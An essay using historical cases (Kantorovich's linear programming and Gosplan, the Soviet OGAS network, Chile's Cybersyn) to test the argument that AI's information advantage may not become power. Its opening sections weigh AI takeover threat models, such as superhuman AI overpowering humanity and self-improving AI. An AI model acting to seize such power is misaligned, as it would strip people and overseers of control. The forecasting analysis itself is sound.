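# When better information did not bring power: historical cases and what they suggest about AI

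## What the historical argument claims and how to test it

People who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence disagree about whether predicting and calculating better than humans will give AI systems power. Some evidence comes from the past century, when a number of organizations and machines processed information better than the institutions around them, but several never replaced those institutions. The historical argument about AI starts from such cases and from the question of why the best forecasters, mathematicians and traders don't run the world if superior information processing brings power.

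Katja Grace's 2022 essay for AI Impacts, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, examines gaps in the case that AI could destroy humanity. She argues that intelligence helps people gain power, but so do money, social standing, allies and visible trustworthiness, and she knows of no reason why a lead in intelligence should eventually outweigh a deficit in the rest. She points out that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and that elected representatives are only slightly smarter than average. She also notes that elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them, and that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world.

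Human history may be a poor guide to machines far outside the human range if people are too alike for differences in intelligence to matter much between them. Grace responds with evidence from chess, where the human range is wide. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 points apart on the Elo rating scale, while the gap between amateur play and random moves is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points. However, the second figure rests on guesses from an online forum, and chess is not much like running a country.

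A stronger objection is statistical. Reaching high office depends on several things, including charisma, ambition, luck and intelligence. Hardly anyone is extreme in all of them, so most presidents and chief executives will be bright but not the brightest. That would be true even if more intelligence, other things equal, always made a person more powerful. Intelligence could therefore be a strong cause of power even though few mathematicians hold high office.

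Institutions make a better test than individuals, partly because so much of what a clever person can do depends on other people. Grace notes that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of a scientist as brilliant as John von Neumann. Groups also tend to think better than their individual members. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* collects experiments, the oldest from 1924, in which groups beat individuals at logic problems, mazes and guessing weights. In a 1952 experiment by Taylor and Faust, however, groups of four did no better than smaller groups at a version of twenty questions.

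Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi take the point further in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), which treats markets, bureaucracies and democracies as information processors. The world is too complex for anyone to grasp, so each reduces it to a summary that people can act on, such as a price or a census category. On this view, a challenger with a better algorithm has to process information better than the whole institution, not just better than the individual officials inside it.

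Corporations do things far beyond the ability of any individual, and they seek power and hold a good deal of it. Grace uses them to show that people can live alongside strong, goal-directed systems and keep the problems more or less under control. But they are also an example of better information processors gaining power, which counts against the claim that this doesn't happen.

### The argument in numbered form

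1. Some past challengers had an information advantage over the institutions of their day.
2. Those challengers did not displace the institutions.
3. AI's advantage is of the same kind.
4. So growing AI capability may not become power.

The conclusion is easy to accept because of the word "may". A single genuine case would show that an information advantage can fail to bring power, and few people would deny that. Forecasters want the stronger claim that AI capability probably won't become power, or will do so slowly. The past cases support that claim only if they are typical, and a collection of only challengers that lost can't show how often challengers lose (selection on the outcome).

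The stronger conclusion also depends heavily on premise 3. Lin Lin's *Intelligence as Infrastructure* (2026) shows why that premise is hard to judge. Lin writes that machines now do mathematics better than any person who has ever lived, but asks, "So what?" Machines beat the best humans at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016, and most mathematicians felt no need to change careers. Lin thinks mathematics is no different in one sense, but that the situation is new in another, because AI that designs better versions of itself seems imminent. Nobody could expect that of a hospital computer in the 1970s, so if Lin is right, a lead that stayed modest in the old cases might not stay modest with AI.

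Grace uses a version of the argument in AI forecasting. So do Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) and Dwarkesh Patel in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and their co-authors expect the opposite in their scenario *AI 2027*. *Cruxes in Katja Grace’s Counterarguments* replies to Grace point by point and holds that superhuman AI could probably overpower humanity.

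### What the terms mean

The historical argument only makes sense if capability and power are different things. If intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals, the most powerful person is the most intelligent by definition, and, as Patel remarks, Stalin was more intelligent than any scientist. That definition would settle the question before anyone had looked at a case.

*Capability* is what a system can do when someone gives it a task. *Power* is the ability to change the world as one intends, including through other people. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's definition, "the ability to modify one's environment". A program that can draft an excellent national budget has a capability, but the power belongs to whoever gets the treasury to spend according to that budget. *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, in The New Atlantis, calls intelligence "potential power", which somebody still has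 to turn into actual power.

A forecast about AI and power has to specify who would gain the power, because it need not be the AI systems themselves. Grace thinks it plausible that AI systems will generally not be paid and that their owners will receive the proceeds of their work. If so, AI capability could give a company or a government a great deal of power while the systems gained none.

An *information advantage* is a measurable lead in prediction, calculation or speed over those who now make the decisions. A reputation for brilliance doesn't count. The comparison must allow decision-makers the tools they already have, which may be better than pencil and paper. Grace gives the example of an AI system that makes pictures. It would be much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one of late 2022, who could use image generators.

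The *incumbent* is the institution or profession that holds the decisions, money or customers when the challenger arrives. *Decision rights* are the recognized authority to make a choice that others will carry out, and knowing better does not confer them. For example, a reader commented on AI Impacts' page about coordinated human action that a company's share price commonly rises as soon as it fires its chief executive, because many people in the market had known for years that keeping him was a mistake. Despite their better judgment, the mistake continued until the board, which had the decision rights, acted.

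### Four ways a challenge can end

Suppose a small firm forecasts river levels more accurately than the national water office, whose forecasts dam operators rely on to decide when to release water. The firm's challenge to the office could end in any of these ways.

| Outcome | What happens | Invented example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocked | The incumbent prevents use of the challenger's method at scale | The office secures a rule that dam operators may follow only official forecasts |
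| Absorbed | The incumbent adopts the method and keeps its own position | The office licenses the firm's model and goes on issuing the forecasts |
| Contained | The challenger thrives within a limited domain and does not expand beyond it | The firm earns a good living from canoe-hire companies, and no dam operator ever signs up |
| Displacement | The challenger takes over the incumbent's decisions, resources or market | Parliament closes the office, and dam operators follow the firm |

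Absorption is the hardest of these to interpret. The incumbent adopts the new method without ceding power to its inventors, and may end up stronger than before. If every ministry, hospital and bank absorbed AI in this way, machines would do most of the calculating and the same institutions would stay in charge. That would fit the historical argument, but it could still change how people live enormously.

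Containment can also be misleading, since a challenger may stay small because something stops it from growing or because its owners are content with its size. In the second case, nobody learns how far it could have gone. The outcome can also change over time. The water office might block the firm in one decade and license its model in the next, so a verdict on a case should state the date it applies to.

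### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply whether the challenger won or lost:

1. How large was the information advantage, and how did anyone measure it?
2. What did the challenger need from others?
3. Who held the decision rights?
4. What happened, in terms of the four outcomes?
5. Did the case really test the information advantage?

Measurement comes first because an apparent lead can disappear in practice. The hospital software company Epic developed a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. A lead can also erode because people change their behavior when they are measured. Farrell and Shalizi recount that senior Chinese officials have rewarded or sidelined provincial administrators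 based on figures such as GDP growth, and that the administrators have found ways to manipulate them.

Even a real lead may be worth little. In Grace's example, forks are already about 95% as good as they can be, so a superhuman fork designer could barely improve them. In a contest, however, a small edge can decide the result, because success depends on being better than the opponent. Any measure of an advantage therefore has to include what it was worth to someone, as well as its size in percentage points.

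A challenger might have needed others to provide data, money, computers or legal permission, or to carry out its decisions. It might also have needed their trust. Grace points out that employers who cannot tell how an AI system will behave have a reason to prefer a human, even if the system performs just as well. These needs vary a lot between fields. A trader can act on a better forecast by buying something, whereas a planner has to get a factory manager to follow the plan. If dependence on others kept past challengers from power, those who needed little should have gone further than those who needed a lot, and the cases can show whether they did.

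Decision rights deserve their own question because some decisions have no correct answer that better calculation could find. Farrell and Shalizi borrow an example from the political scientist Herbert Simon and two co-authors. The Work Projects Administration, a US jobs agency during the Depression, had to choose between policies that would stimulate the economy and policies that would give immediate help to the unemployed. More computing power might have helped its officials work out what each choice would cost, but it could not have settled how much of one aim to give up for the other.

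Bullock and colleagues (2025), whom Farrell and Shalizi criticize, don't accept that this protects human officials. They argue that advanced AI agents could weigh such trade-offs dispassionately and more predictably than people do. Perhaps AI agents could, but someone still has to choose how much each aim counts, and a legislature may not want to give up that choice. An incumbent's refusal of a better answer to a question that everyone agreed on is therefore much stronger evidence for the historical argument than a refusal to let an outsider decide what the aims should be.

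The question of whether a case tested the information advantage at all matters because the outcome may have had another cause. If the river firm folds because its founder emptied the accounts, we learn nothing from its failure about forecasts and power. If its model never ran on a real river, nobody knows whether it had an advantage, and the case doesn't support premise 1. The case supports premise 2 only if the firm had a proven lead and the dam operators knew of it but kept following the water office. Successes need the same check. If the water office closed but the firm's owner was the minister's brother-in-law, the closure is poor evidence that better forecasts bring power.

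## Kantorovich's linear programming and the Soviet planning agency

In 1938 a Soviet industrial organization called the Plywood Trust asked Leonid Kantorovich, a young mathematics professor in Leningrad, how to divide up the time of its eight machines for peeling wood into thin sheets. The trust needed five kinds of sheet in fixed proportions, and some machines were relatively better at one kind and some at another. The engineers wanted to make as many sheets as possible in those proportions.

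Kantorovich's answer was an early form of linear programming, a way to find the best use of limited resources when everything scales in proportion, so that twice the machine time gives twice the output. He soon came to think the same mathematics could be used to plan the whole Soviet economy, but Gosplan, the state planning agency, turned him down.

### Finding a plan by inventing prices

Gardner (1990), in *L. V. Kantorovich*, explains the idea with two machines and two kinds of wood, which the plant needs in equal amounts. The first machine can peel 10 units of either kind. The second can peel 20 units of type 1 or 40 units of type 2. If each machine produced equal amounts of both, the plant would get about 18 units of each. If the first machine instead peeled only type 1 and the second spent half its time on each type, the plant would get 20 of each.

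Anyone can find that plan by trial and error, but the real problem was much bigger. NeMoskva (2026), a Russian news outlet, reports that checking every candidate plan would have required solving 5 billion systems of equations, each with 12 unknowns.

Kantorovich got around this by giving each kind of wood a made-up price and adjusting the prices until they led to the best plan. In Gardner's example, suppose type 1 starts at 5 and type 2 at 3, and each machine makes whatever earns more. The first machine makes type 1, which earns 50 rather than 30. The second makes type 2, which earns 120 rather than 100. The plant has 10 units of type 1 and 40 of type 2. Type 1 is scarce, so its price should go up. At a price of 6, the second machine earns 120 either way, so it can divide its time between the two types as the best plan requires.

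Solving the plywood problem took seven such rounds. The best plan yields about 5% more than having every machine make the required mixture by itself, based on the machine data that Gardner reprints. NeMoskva also reports a 5% gain, at no extra cost.

In a booklet, Kantorovich (1939) applied the method to other problems, including choosing fuels and reducing scrap. Most copies went to ministries and other official bodies, but according to Nitusov's *Leonid Vitalyevich Kantorovich*, no official response ever came.

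Kantorovich had a working method years before his Western counterparts. Gardner doubts that he deserves sole credit for linear programming, because he never wrote down a procedure that would handle every linear programming problem. The American mathematician George Dantzig developed a fully general method, the simplex algorithm, in 1947. However, van de Panne and Rahnama show in *The First Algorithm for Linear Programming* that Kantorovich's method is equivalent to Dantzig's with a special rule for choosing the next step.

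### Cutting bars with less waste

Kantorovich and the geometer Viktor Zalgaller published a book on cutting industrial materials in 1951. Uchoa and Sadykov (2024), in *Kantorovich and Zalgaller (1951)*, reproduce one of the book's examples. A factory has bars of length 5,000. Each article it makes needs two pieces of length 1,400, four of 950 and one of 650.

The simplest approach is to cut only one kind of piece from each bar. A bar gives three pieces of 1,400, five of 950 or seven of 650, so one article uses 2/3 + 4/5 + 1/7 of a bar, or about 1.61 bars. The best plan mixes the pieces and uses these three patterns equally often:

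| Pattern | Pieces of 1,400 | Pieces of 950 | Pieces of 650 | Length left over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 0 | 1 | 150 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 0 | 250 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 1 | 100 |

To make 100 articles, the factory cuts 50 bars in each pattern. These 150 bars, or 1.5 per article, give it exactly the 200, 400 and 100 pieces it needs.

The best plan uses about 7% less metal than the simple approach and produces over two thirds less scrap. The pieces for one article have a total length of 7,250. The simple approach uses about 8,050 and wastes 800, while the best plan uses 7,500 and wastes 250. This reduction in scrap mattered when a real factory tried the method.

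The factory could use prices again to confirm that no other plan would need fewer bars. Suppose each piece of 1,400 has a price of 0.3 bars, each piece of 950 a price of 0.2 and each piece of 650 a price of 0.1. The pieces in each of the three patterns are then worth exactly one bar, and no other pattern that fits on a bar is worth more. The pieces for one article are worth (2 × 0.3) + (4 × 0.2) + (1 × 0.1) = 1.5 bars. Since a bar can't yield pieces worth more than one bar, no plan can make an article from fewer than 1.5 bars.

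Kantorovich and Zalgaller also used this test to find the plan. Partway through, they had a plan that needed about 1.51 bars per article. At the prices it implied, the pieces in pattern C were worth 46/45 of a bar, so they added pattern C, worked out the new prices and searched again. This time they found no pattern worth more than a bar and could stop. They did each search on paper, by sliding one copy of a diagram over another on a semi-transparent sheet.

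These are shadow prices. They are computed from the best plan and measure the gain from having one more unit of something scarce. If a worker found a spare piece of 1,400, the factory would save 0.3 bars. The piece of 650 is 13% as long as a bar, but its shadow price is only 10% of a bar because it can be cut from material that would otherwise be wasted. If the factory needed a different mix of pieces, the prices could change, even though the work of making each cut would stay the same.

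### The clash with the labor theory of value

Kantorovich's prices came from scarcity, whereas in Marxist economics the value of a good comes from the labor needed to produce it. Uchoa and Sadykov add that some of his models treated labor as a limited resource like machine time and energy, which took away its special status.

They think that the Marxists at Gosplan "were not crazy" to object. Most economists outside the Soviet bloc had come to believe that a good's value depends on the gain from one more unit of it, which is what a shadow price measures. Kantorovich took care to avoid the word "price", writing instead of "resolving multipliers" in 1939, "indices" in 1951, and later "objectively determined valuations". Vershik (2007), one of Kantorovich's students, remarks in his memoir *L. V. Kantorovich and linear programming* that Marxists were defenseless against the word "objectively".

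Changing the vocabulary couldn't remove the problem, because prices were part of the method. Gardner stresses that every optimal plan implies a set of shadow prices, even if the plan lists only quantities. Managers who try to maximize value at the wrong prices will miss the best plan. A single factory could use shadow prices in its own calculations. To plan the whole country this way, Gosplan would have had to reform prices throughout the economy as well as improve its calculations. The reform would have had to include prices for land, water and forests, which planners had treated as free.

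### The Egorov railway-car plant

Zalgaller tested the cutting methods at the Egorov railway-car plant in Leningrad in 1948 and 1949, under Kantorovich's supervision. The plant used a lot of sheet metal, and one of its actual problems, included in the 1951 book, involved cutting 71 different rectangular parts. Kantorovich writes in his Nobel autobiography, *Leonid Vitaliyevich Kantorovich*, that the methods saved material, but he doesn't say how much.

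The savings are better known for the trouble they caused with the plant's targets. According to NeMoskva, the plant raised the share of its metal that it used by 4%. It then produced too little waste to meet its scrap quota and nearly lost its bonus. The next year, the plant was required to improve by another 4%, which would have meant using 101% of its metal. The Academy of Sciences had to explain in writing that using more than 100% was impossible.

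Gardner gives a different account, taken from the economist Aron Katsenelinboigen, who wrote that scrap fell by 50%. Steel plants in the region depended on that scrap, and party officials in Leningrad summoned Kantorovich for allegedly sabotaging the economy. The military, which needed him for its atomic program, got him out of trouble.

The figures in both versions are second-hand, and good anecdotes are often embellished in retelling, but the figures are consistent with each other. If the plant went from using 93% of its metal to using 97%, its scrap fell by slightly more than half, and another four-point gain would take it to 101%. Vershik gives no figures, but he recalls that proposals for optimal cutting conflicted with bonuses for collecting waste. Scientific Russia also mentions both the missed scrap target and the impossible new one. It is therefore fairly safe to believe in the conflict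 over targets, but not in the exact percentages.

A manager who had been through this would have had little reason to welcome another improvement. Vershik recalls attempts to introduce optimization at several other plants, including a locomotive works in Kolomna, and says that the people who should have been most interested resisted it. He concludes that the Soviet system was inherently unable to accept innovation, which seems too strong, because he also describes a success. In about 1959 the authorities asked Kantorovich to look into taxi fares. Drivers were turning down short trips, so he suggested an initial charge and a lower rate per kilometer. The government introduced his recommendations in 1961, and Vershik says that Kantorovich's predictions of how demand would respond were entirely accurate. In this case the authorities had asked for the advice, and no factory lost its bonus by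 following it.

### From Gosplan's refusal to the Nobel prize

Kantorovich had already approached Gosplan. In 1942, after his evacuation from besieged Leningrad, he finished a manuscript on planning the whole economy and sent it to the agency. Officials condemned it at a meeting in 1943. Uchoa and Sadykov report that one speaker said "the fascist Pareto," a reference to the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, had already proposed an optimum. Officials also discussed privately whether to arrest Kantorovich. He gave up work on the theory of planning and fell into a depression.

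An unspoken ban followed. Vershik says it lasted until 1956 and covered even some of the mathematics. Kantorovich himself remained in favor. He won a Stalin Prize in 1949 for other mathematical work and could publish on cutting metal as long as he wrote for engineers.

In 1954 Gosplan said more explicitly which uses of Kantorovich's method it would accept. A supporter of his at Leningrad University had written to the Soviet premier, promising that optimization would raise national output by at least 50%. Gosplan's economists replied that the method was incompatible with the labor theory of value and would need too much information and computation. But they did not object to using it for transport and for cutting materials, as long as it stayed at the level of localities and industries.

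The political climate improved after Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin in 1956. Kantorovich began to lecture on linear programming, and in 1959 he published a version of the wartime manuscript as *The Best Use of Economic Resources*. The next year, more than 600 people attended a conference on mathematics in economics, including Viktor Glushkov, who later proposed OGAS, a national computer network for economic control. Kantorovich criticized mainstream Soviet economists for their aversion to mathematics, and his opponents called his approach bourgeois economics in disguise.

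Kantorovich won the argument, at least within science. He helped to run a new laboratory in Novosibirsk, and the Academy of Sciences founded the Central Economic Mathematical Institute in Moscow in 1963. He shared the Lenin Prize in 1965. In 1975 he shared the Nobel prize in economics with Tjalling Koopmans, who had developed similar ideas in the United States.

None of this gave Kantorovich decision-making authority over the national plan. He advised government bodies and sat on a state commission on prices, but Vershik writes that he remained a captive rather than a principal expert to the end. Gardner finds that explicit use of programming methods remained mostly limited to transport and related problems. In the early 1980s Kantorovich complained that the number of industries using such calculations had halved.

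For the national plan, the outcome was *blocked* from 1943 until Kantorovich's death in 1986. In factories and transport it was *contained*, since Gosplan tolerated the method there but it never spread to the plan as a whole. There was also a little absorption, as planners eventually put a value on some natural resources, which Kantorovich counted among his greatest successes. The new institutes mostly produced research and trained economists while Gosplan continued to draw up the plan in its own way, so they were not absorption on a larger scale.

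In the West, a large paper mill was routinely using linear programming by 1963 to decide how to cut its rolls, with a method that two researchers had developed independently of Kantorovich. Western firms adopted linear programming far more readily than Soviet plants did, but they used it as a tool for their existing managers. A friendlier reception might have made the Soviet Union richer without giving mathematicians any more power.

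### Whether Gosplan had practical reasons

Gosplan may have been right to refuse, whatever its officials thought about Marx. The plywood problem had 36 unknowns, and Kantorovich could solve it by hand. Gardner thinks that a detailed optimal plan for the whole economy would require hundreds of thousands of shadow prices, and that even the computers of 1990 couldn't store and process all the data. In 1943 Gosplan had no electronic computers. The tabulating machines that Kantorovich studied during the war did about two additions a second and took five to eight seconds for one multiplication, according to Nitusov. It was also a bad time to propose an experiment. Nitusov points out that the government was trying to win a war and restore its industry, and wanted the economy to run steadily.

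As computers improved, some enthusiasts in the 1960s hoped to calculate the optimal plan in Moscow. Their opponents called this "computomania". Kantorovich didn't share the hope, though he saw that computers could help with large practical problems, especially in individual firms.

The plants could also have done part of the work. In 1960 Dantzig and Philip Wolfe published a method in which a central agency doesn't need to know every detail of every plant. The agency announces prices for shared resources, the plants reply with what they would produce at those prices, and the agency adjusts the prices until the plans fit together. The method works only if the plants answer honestly.

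Bad data was probably the harder problem. Said (2016), in *Optimizing things in the USSR*, describes reformers of the late 1960s known as the "optimal planners", who wanted to use linear programming to decide which steel plants should make which tubes. Said adds that Soviet administrators couldn't get their accounts right. The Egorov story suggests one reason. If planners raise the target of any plant that improves, its managers have reason to hide how much it could produce. Even a perfect algorithm would then base its plan on false figures. Gardner notes that Kantorovich's school never found an answer to such problems, and that Kantorovich took little interest in the institutions an optimal plan would need.

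Going from a factory to a country raises two further difficulties. Gardner's extension of the argument requires, roughly, that a mixture of two workable plans is also workable. This is reasonable for hours of machine time, but not always for steelworks, because half a blast furnace doesn't produce half as much iron. The method also has to start from a chosen mix of goods. In a factory, the product's design fixes that mix, but the Soviet leadership had to decide the ratio of tanks to shoes.

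These reasons explain why a sensible official would not have handed the national plan to Kantorovich, but not why officials talked of arresting him or why he couldn't teach linear programming for more than a decade. They also don't explain the resistance in factories, where the calculations were small enough to do on paper and the savings were real. Those problems were mostly caused by ideology and badly designed targets.

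Kantorovich had a proven information advantage in peeling wood and cutting metal, and in those fields his case is good evidence that institutions can waste a better method. He never had the chance to show that he could plan an economy better than Gosplan, so Gosplan's refusal of his larger proposal is much weaker evidence that a superior planner can fail to gain power.

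## National computer networks for economic control: the Soviet OGAS and Chile's Cybersyn

Kantorovich offered Soviet planners a better way to calculate, but any calculation needs accurate and timely figures. In 1962 Viktor Glushkov, the head of the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, began to design a nationwide computer network that would collect data from factories, mines and farms and help the government manage them. The project became known as OGAS, from the Russian for "All-State Automated System". In 1971 Chile began a much smaller project, Cybersyn, to connect nationalized factories to a computer in Santiago by telex, a service that sent typed messages from machine to machine.

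Both projects grew out of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Cyberneticians thought an economy would stay on course only if news of a problem quickly reached someone who could correct it. Neither network ever ran an economy. Soviet officials refused to build OGAS as Glushkov designed it. Chile's government supported Cybersyn, but the project ended when the army overthrew that government.

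### What Glushkov wanted to build

Much of the inside story of OGAS comes from Glushkov, who dictated it to his daughter in January 1982, a few weeks before he died. Malinovsky (2010) includes it in *Pioneers of Soviet Computing*. The account is bitter and one-sided, and Glushkov even suspected that the CIA had tricked Soviet leaders into neglecting computers. He is probably more reliable on what he proposed than on why others opposed it.

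P2P Foundation's *OGAS* describes a planned network with three levels: a computer center in Moscow, up to 200 centers in other major cities and up to 20,000 local terminals. Large factories and ministries would have their own local sites, while small enterprises would share sites.

Soviet plants sent reports to regional statistical offices, and the statistical and planning agencies still used mechanical calculators dating from 1939. OGAS would have let a planner in Moscow look up directly how much cement a plant near Vladivostok had made that week, once the system had checked his identity. The same data would also have fed mathematical models for managing the economy. Glushkov wanted to include electronic money as well, but the president of the Academy of Sciences persuaded him to leave it out because it would cause too much controversy.

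The economist Vasily Nemchinov and his students proposed a more modest system of large computing centers, where officials would bring their problems and take home the results. This would have sped up the arithmetic and left every office in charge of its own figures. Glushkov thought this plan was already out of date, since his institute was processing measurements sent from a research ship in the Atlantic.

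His version would have taken control of information away from many people. The Central Statistical Administration, which collected the country's economic figures, would no longer have stood between planners and factories. Ministries would no longer have decided what outsiders learned about their plants, and factory managers would have found it harder to hide how much they could produce.

### From Kitov's letter to the Politburo

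Anatoly Kitov, the head of the Defense Ministry's computer center, had made a similar proposal before Glushkov. In January 1959 he wrote to Khrushchev that computers should take over much of economic management. According to TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was*, he promised an enormous gain in efficiency and admitted that the change would drastically reduce the administrative staff, then almost a million people. In response, the leadership agreed to speed up the production of computers.

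That autumn Kitov went further and proposed that the armed forces' computer centers should also serve the civilian economy. This made technical sense, since the country had few computers and the military had staff who could keep them running. However, Kitov's report also sharply criticized the Defense Ministry, his own employer, for neglecting computers, which probably hurt his proposal. A commission from the ministry reviewed the report and rejected the proposal, and Kitov lost both his job and his party membership. Malinovsky thinks that officials feared losing power, while P2P Foundation attributes the rejection to the military's reluctance to share information with civilian planners.

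Glushkov had a much better start. Alexei Kosygin, then a deputy premier, approved his idea in November 1962, and the government made Glushkov chairman of a commission to develop it. He could visit any minister, or sit in the Gosplan chairman's office and watch him make decisions. He spent a week studying the Central Statistical Administration, and in 1963 he visited at least a hundred factories, mines, farms and other sites.

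Even so, the commission cut the economic models from his plan and kept only the network. Vadim Starovsky, head of the Central Statistical Administration, was one of the strongest opponents. He argued that Lenin had started the agency and that it was doing its job well. In November 1964 the government gave the project to his agency to rework.

Starovsky's staff spent two years on the design. Glushkov complains that they started from the existing paperwork instead of asking what the country would need. They estimated how fast the computers would have to be by counting the documents that reached offices in Arkhangelsk and Nukus, both far from Moscow. A new commission rejected their design. Glushkov suggested going ahead with technical development anyway, but the commission rejected that too and gave the job to Gosplan. By 1968 Gosplan still had no design, but it had drafted a decree under which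 each ministry would build its own system, and the systems would supposedly merge at the end.

Cost was another problem. Glushkov told Kosygin that OGAS would take 15 years and 20 billion rubles, and that it was more complicated than the space and nuclear programs combined. He expected the first 5 billion rubles to pay for themselves within five years, and the whole program to bring in at least 100 billion. By his account, rival economists told Kosygin that their reform would cost only the paper the decree was printed on.

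The project revived at the end of the 1960s, when Soviet leaders heard about ARPANET, the American research network that later grew into the internet. Glushkov, by then deputy chairman of another commission, wanted a new state committee to take charge of OGAS, with 10 to 15 research institutes under it. He says every member of the commission agreed except Finance Minister Garbuzov.

The Politburo, the party's ruling body, considered the plan on October 1, 1970. New East Digital Archive reports that Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, and Kosygin, by then premier, had promised their backing. But Brezhnev was in Azerbaijan for an anniversary and Kosygin was in Egypt for President Nasser's funeral. Garbuzov told the meeting about a poultry farm he had seen on a trip to Minsk, where a computer played music whenever a hen laid an egg. He said the country should automate all its poultry farms before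 considering a system for the whole government.

The Politburo compromised. A department of an existing science committee, rather than the proposed state committee, would build a network of computer centers, but without the models for managing the economy. Glushkov warned that by the second half of the 1970s the economy would be in such trouble that the leadership would have to return to the question. He turned down the job of first deputy to the official in charge because he thought nobody could build OGAS from that position.

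Kosygin had commissioned the system, but he also had a reason to fear it, so his presence might not have changed the result. Glushkov learned two years later that Garbuzov had warned Kosygin that the party's Central Committee would use the new state committee to monitor his decisions.

### The systems that ministries built for themselves

Soviet officials were much more willing to put computers inside their own organizations. In 1965 the director of a television factory in Lvov heard Glushkov give a lecture and offered him the factory for a trial. Glushkov sent a team of 15, who had a control system in place after two years. His institute then developed a standard version for other plants, and the government ordered 600 systems based on it for nine defense ministries. Only one ministry adopted the standard version widely, and others already had their own systems and did not want to change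 them.

By the 1980s, according to P2P Foundation, OGAS had broken up into separate factory systems that could not exchange data. A declassified CIA report on these systems found that few industrial plants had even a local network. It predicted that managers would resist more closely integrated systems, which leave "little room for error or obfuscation". Senior managers might also worry that shared computing would weaken their control, while their subordinates might worry about the opposite.

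The national system was *blocked*, but the ministries *absorbed* the part of the technology they could use without giving up control of their data.

### Two explanations for the failure

Gerovitch's *InterNyet* (2008) follows the Soviet network proposals through the party and government agencies that debated and rewrote them, focusing on the relationship between information and power. In a later essay, *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009), he argues that computerized decision-making threatened the established hierarchy, so officials at every level delayed it with reviews and reorganizations. As they gradually weakened the idea of a general economic reform, the network lost its definite purpose.

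*How Not to Network a Nation* (Peters 2016) starts from Gerovitch's article but blames OGAS's failure on unregulated competition between self-interested institutions. ARPANET, by contrast, had well-managed state subsidies and researchers who worked together. Peters concludes that "the capitalists behaved like socialists while the socialists behaved like capitalists." A passage quoted in the Danny Reviews review of the book describes Soviet administration as having "too much, not too little flexibility".

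Gerovitch describes a hierarchy strong enough to protect itself, whereas Peters describes one too weak to make its own agencies cooperate. Gerovitch also stresses a severe shortage of computers. All of Lithuania had nine in 1968, and the Moscow institute that was supposed to develop a national economic system got its first in 1967 and had to install it in a high school. Peters (2016), in *The Soviet Internet*, sets technological backwardness aside because the Soviet military had working networks. Those networks prove that Soviet engineers knew how to connect computers, but not that the country had enough of them for 20,000 sites.

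There is some evidence for both explanations. Starovsky's resistance fits Gerovitch's, since OGAS would have ended his agency's control over national statistics. The Defense Ministry's response to a request from economists fits Peters's better. In the mid-1960s, they asked the ministry to open the network it was building to civilian use. The ministry replied that it was getting all the money it asked for while the economists were getting nothing, and that if they cooperated, neither would get any.

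Events after 1970 also give some support to Peters's account. Gerovitch thinks ARPANET may have been feasible because its aim, to share computers among research groups, was so modest. But the Soviet Union didn't get a national network even after the Politburo's compromise removed the most ambitious part of OGAS, so fear of computerized planning can't fully explain the failure.

### Whether OGAS had an advantage to lose

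OGAS was never built, so its forecasts and plans could not be compared with Gosplan's. The projected return of 100 billion rubles was an estimate by Glushkov, the project's main proponent. The Lvov system shows that his institute could computerize a factory, but a national economy is far more complex. His models would also have faced the doubts about data and computing power that applied to Kantorovich's national plan.

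Some American officials were convinced that the Soviet advantage was real. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an assistant to President Kennedy, warned that the Soviet commitment to cybernetics would give the USSR "a tremendous advantage" and that if the United States kept neglecting the field, "we are finished". His source was a CIA specialist who, according to Gerovitch, had mistaken Soviet scientists' enthusiasm for government policy.

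Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set up a panel of experts to study the Soviet effort. One member, the economist Kenneth Arrow, thought Soviet mathematical planning was no more than what American corporations were already doing. He wrote that the Soviets were collecting a huge amount of economic data, but that nobody had worked out how to use it well. Wiesner visited the Soviet Union in 1964 and could find only one modern automated factory, a champagne bottling plant.

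Like Kantorovich's national plan, OGAS is therefore poor evidence for the historical argument. Officials could also have turned it down without selfish motives, since any finance minister should hesitate to spend 20 billion rubles on an untested system that its own designer considers harder than the space program.

The case is better evidence about how a new system gets the chance to prove itself. Glushkov could try out a factory system once one director invited him in. To test a national system, he needed data and cooperation from agencies that stood to lose from it, and the government twice asked such an agency to redesign the project. Opponents of OGAS could therefore prevent a test that might have shown whether it had an advantage.

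### Stafford Beer's plan for Chile

Salvador Allende, a socialist, became president of Chile in November 1970 and quickly began to nationalize industry. The historian Eden Medina (2006), in *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation*, describes the management problem that followed. By the end of 1971 the state had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 other companies. Fewer than a quarter of the firms expropriated in the first year had been on the government's list of firms to nationalize, and workers had sometimes seized factories against Allende's wishes. The parties in his coalition got equal shares of the management posts, whether or not they had enough competent people to fill them. In some plants, workers refused to listen to managers from other parties.

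In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development agency that was running the nationalization, wrote to the British consultant Stafford Beer for advice. Beer had spent years applying cybernetics to business, starting in the steel industry. He arrived in Chile in November and explained his ideas to Allende within days. His model of an organization had five levels and was based on the human nervous system. Allende, who had trained as a pathologist, understood it at once. Beer had reserved the top level for the president, but when he reached it in his explanation, Allende said, "At last, *el pueblo*" ("the people").

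Beer had very little equipment. The national computer agency had four mainframes, all in heavy demand, and could spare time on only one. But the state telecommunications company had 400 telex machines in storage, which the previous government had bought and never installed. Medina explains in *Project Cybersyn* that Beer planned to place telex machines around the country and use them to send production figures to the single computer.

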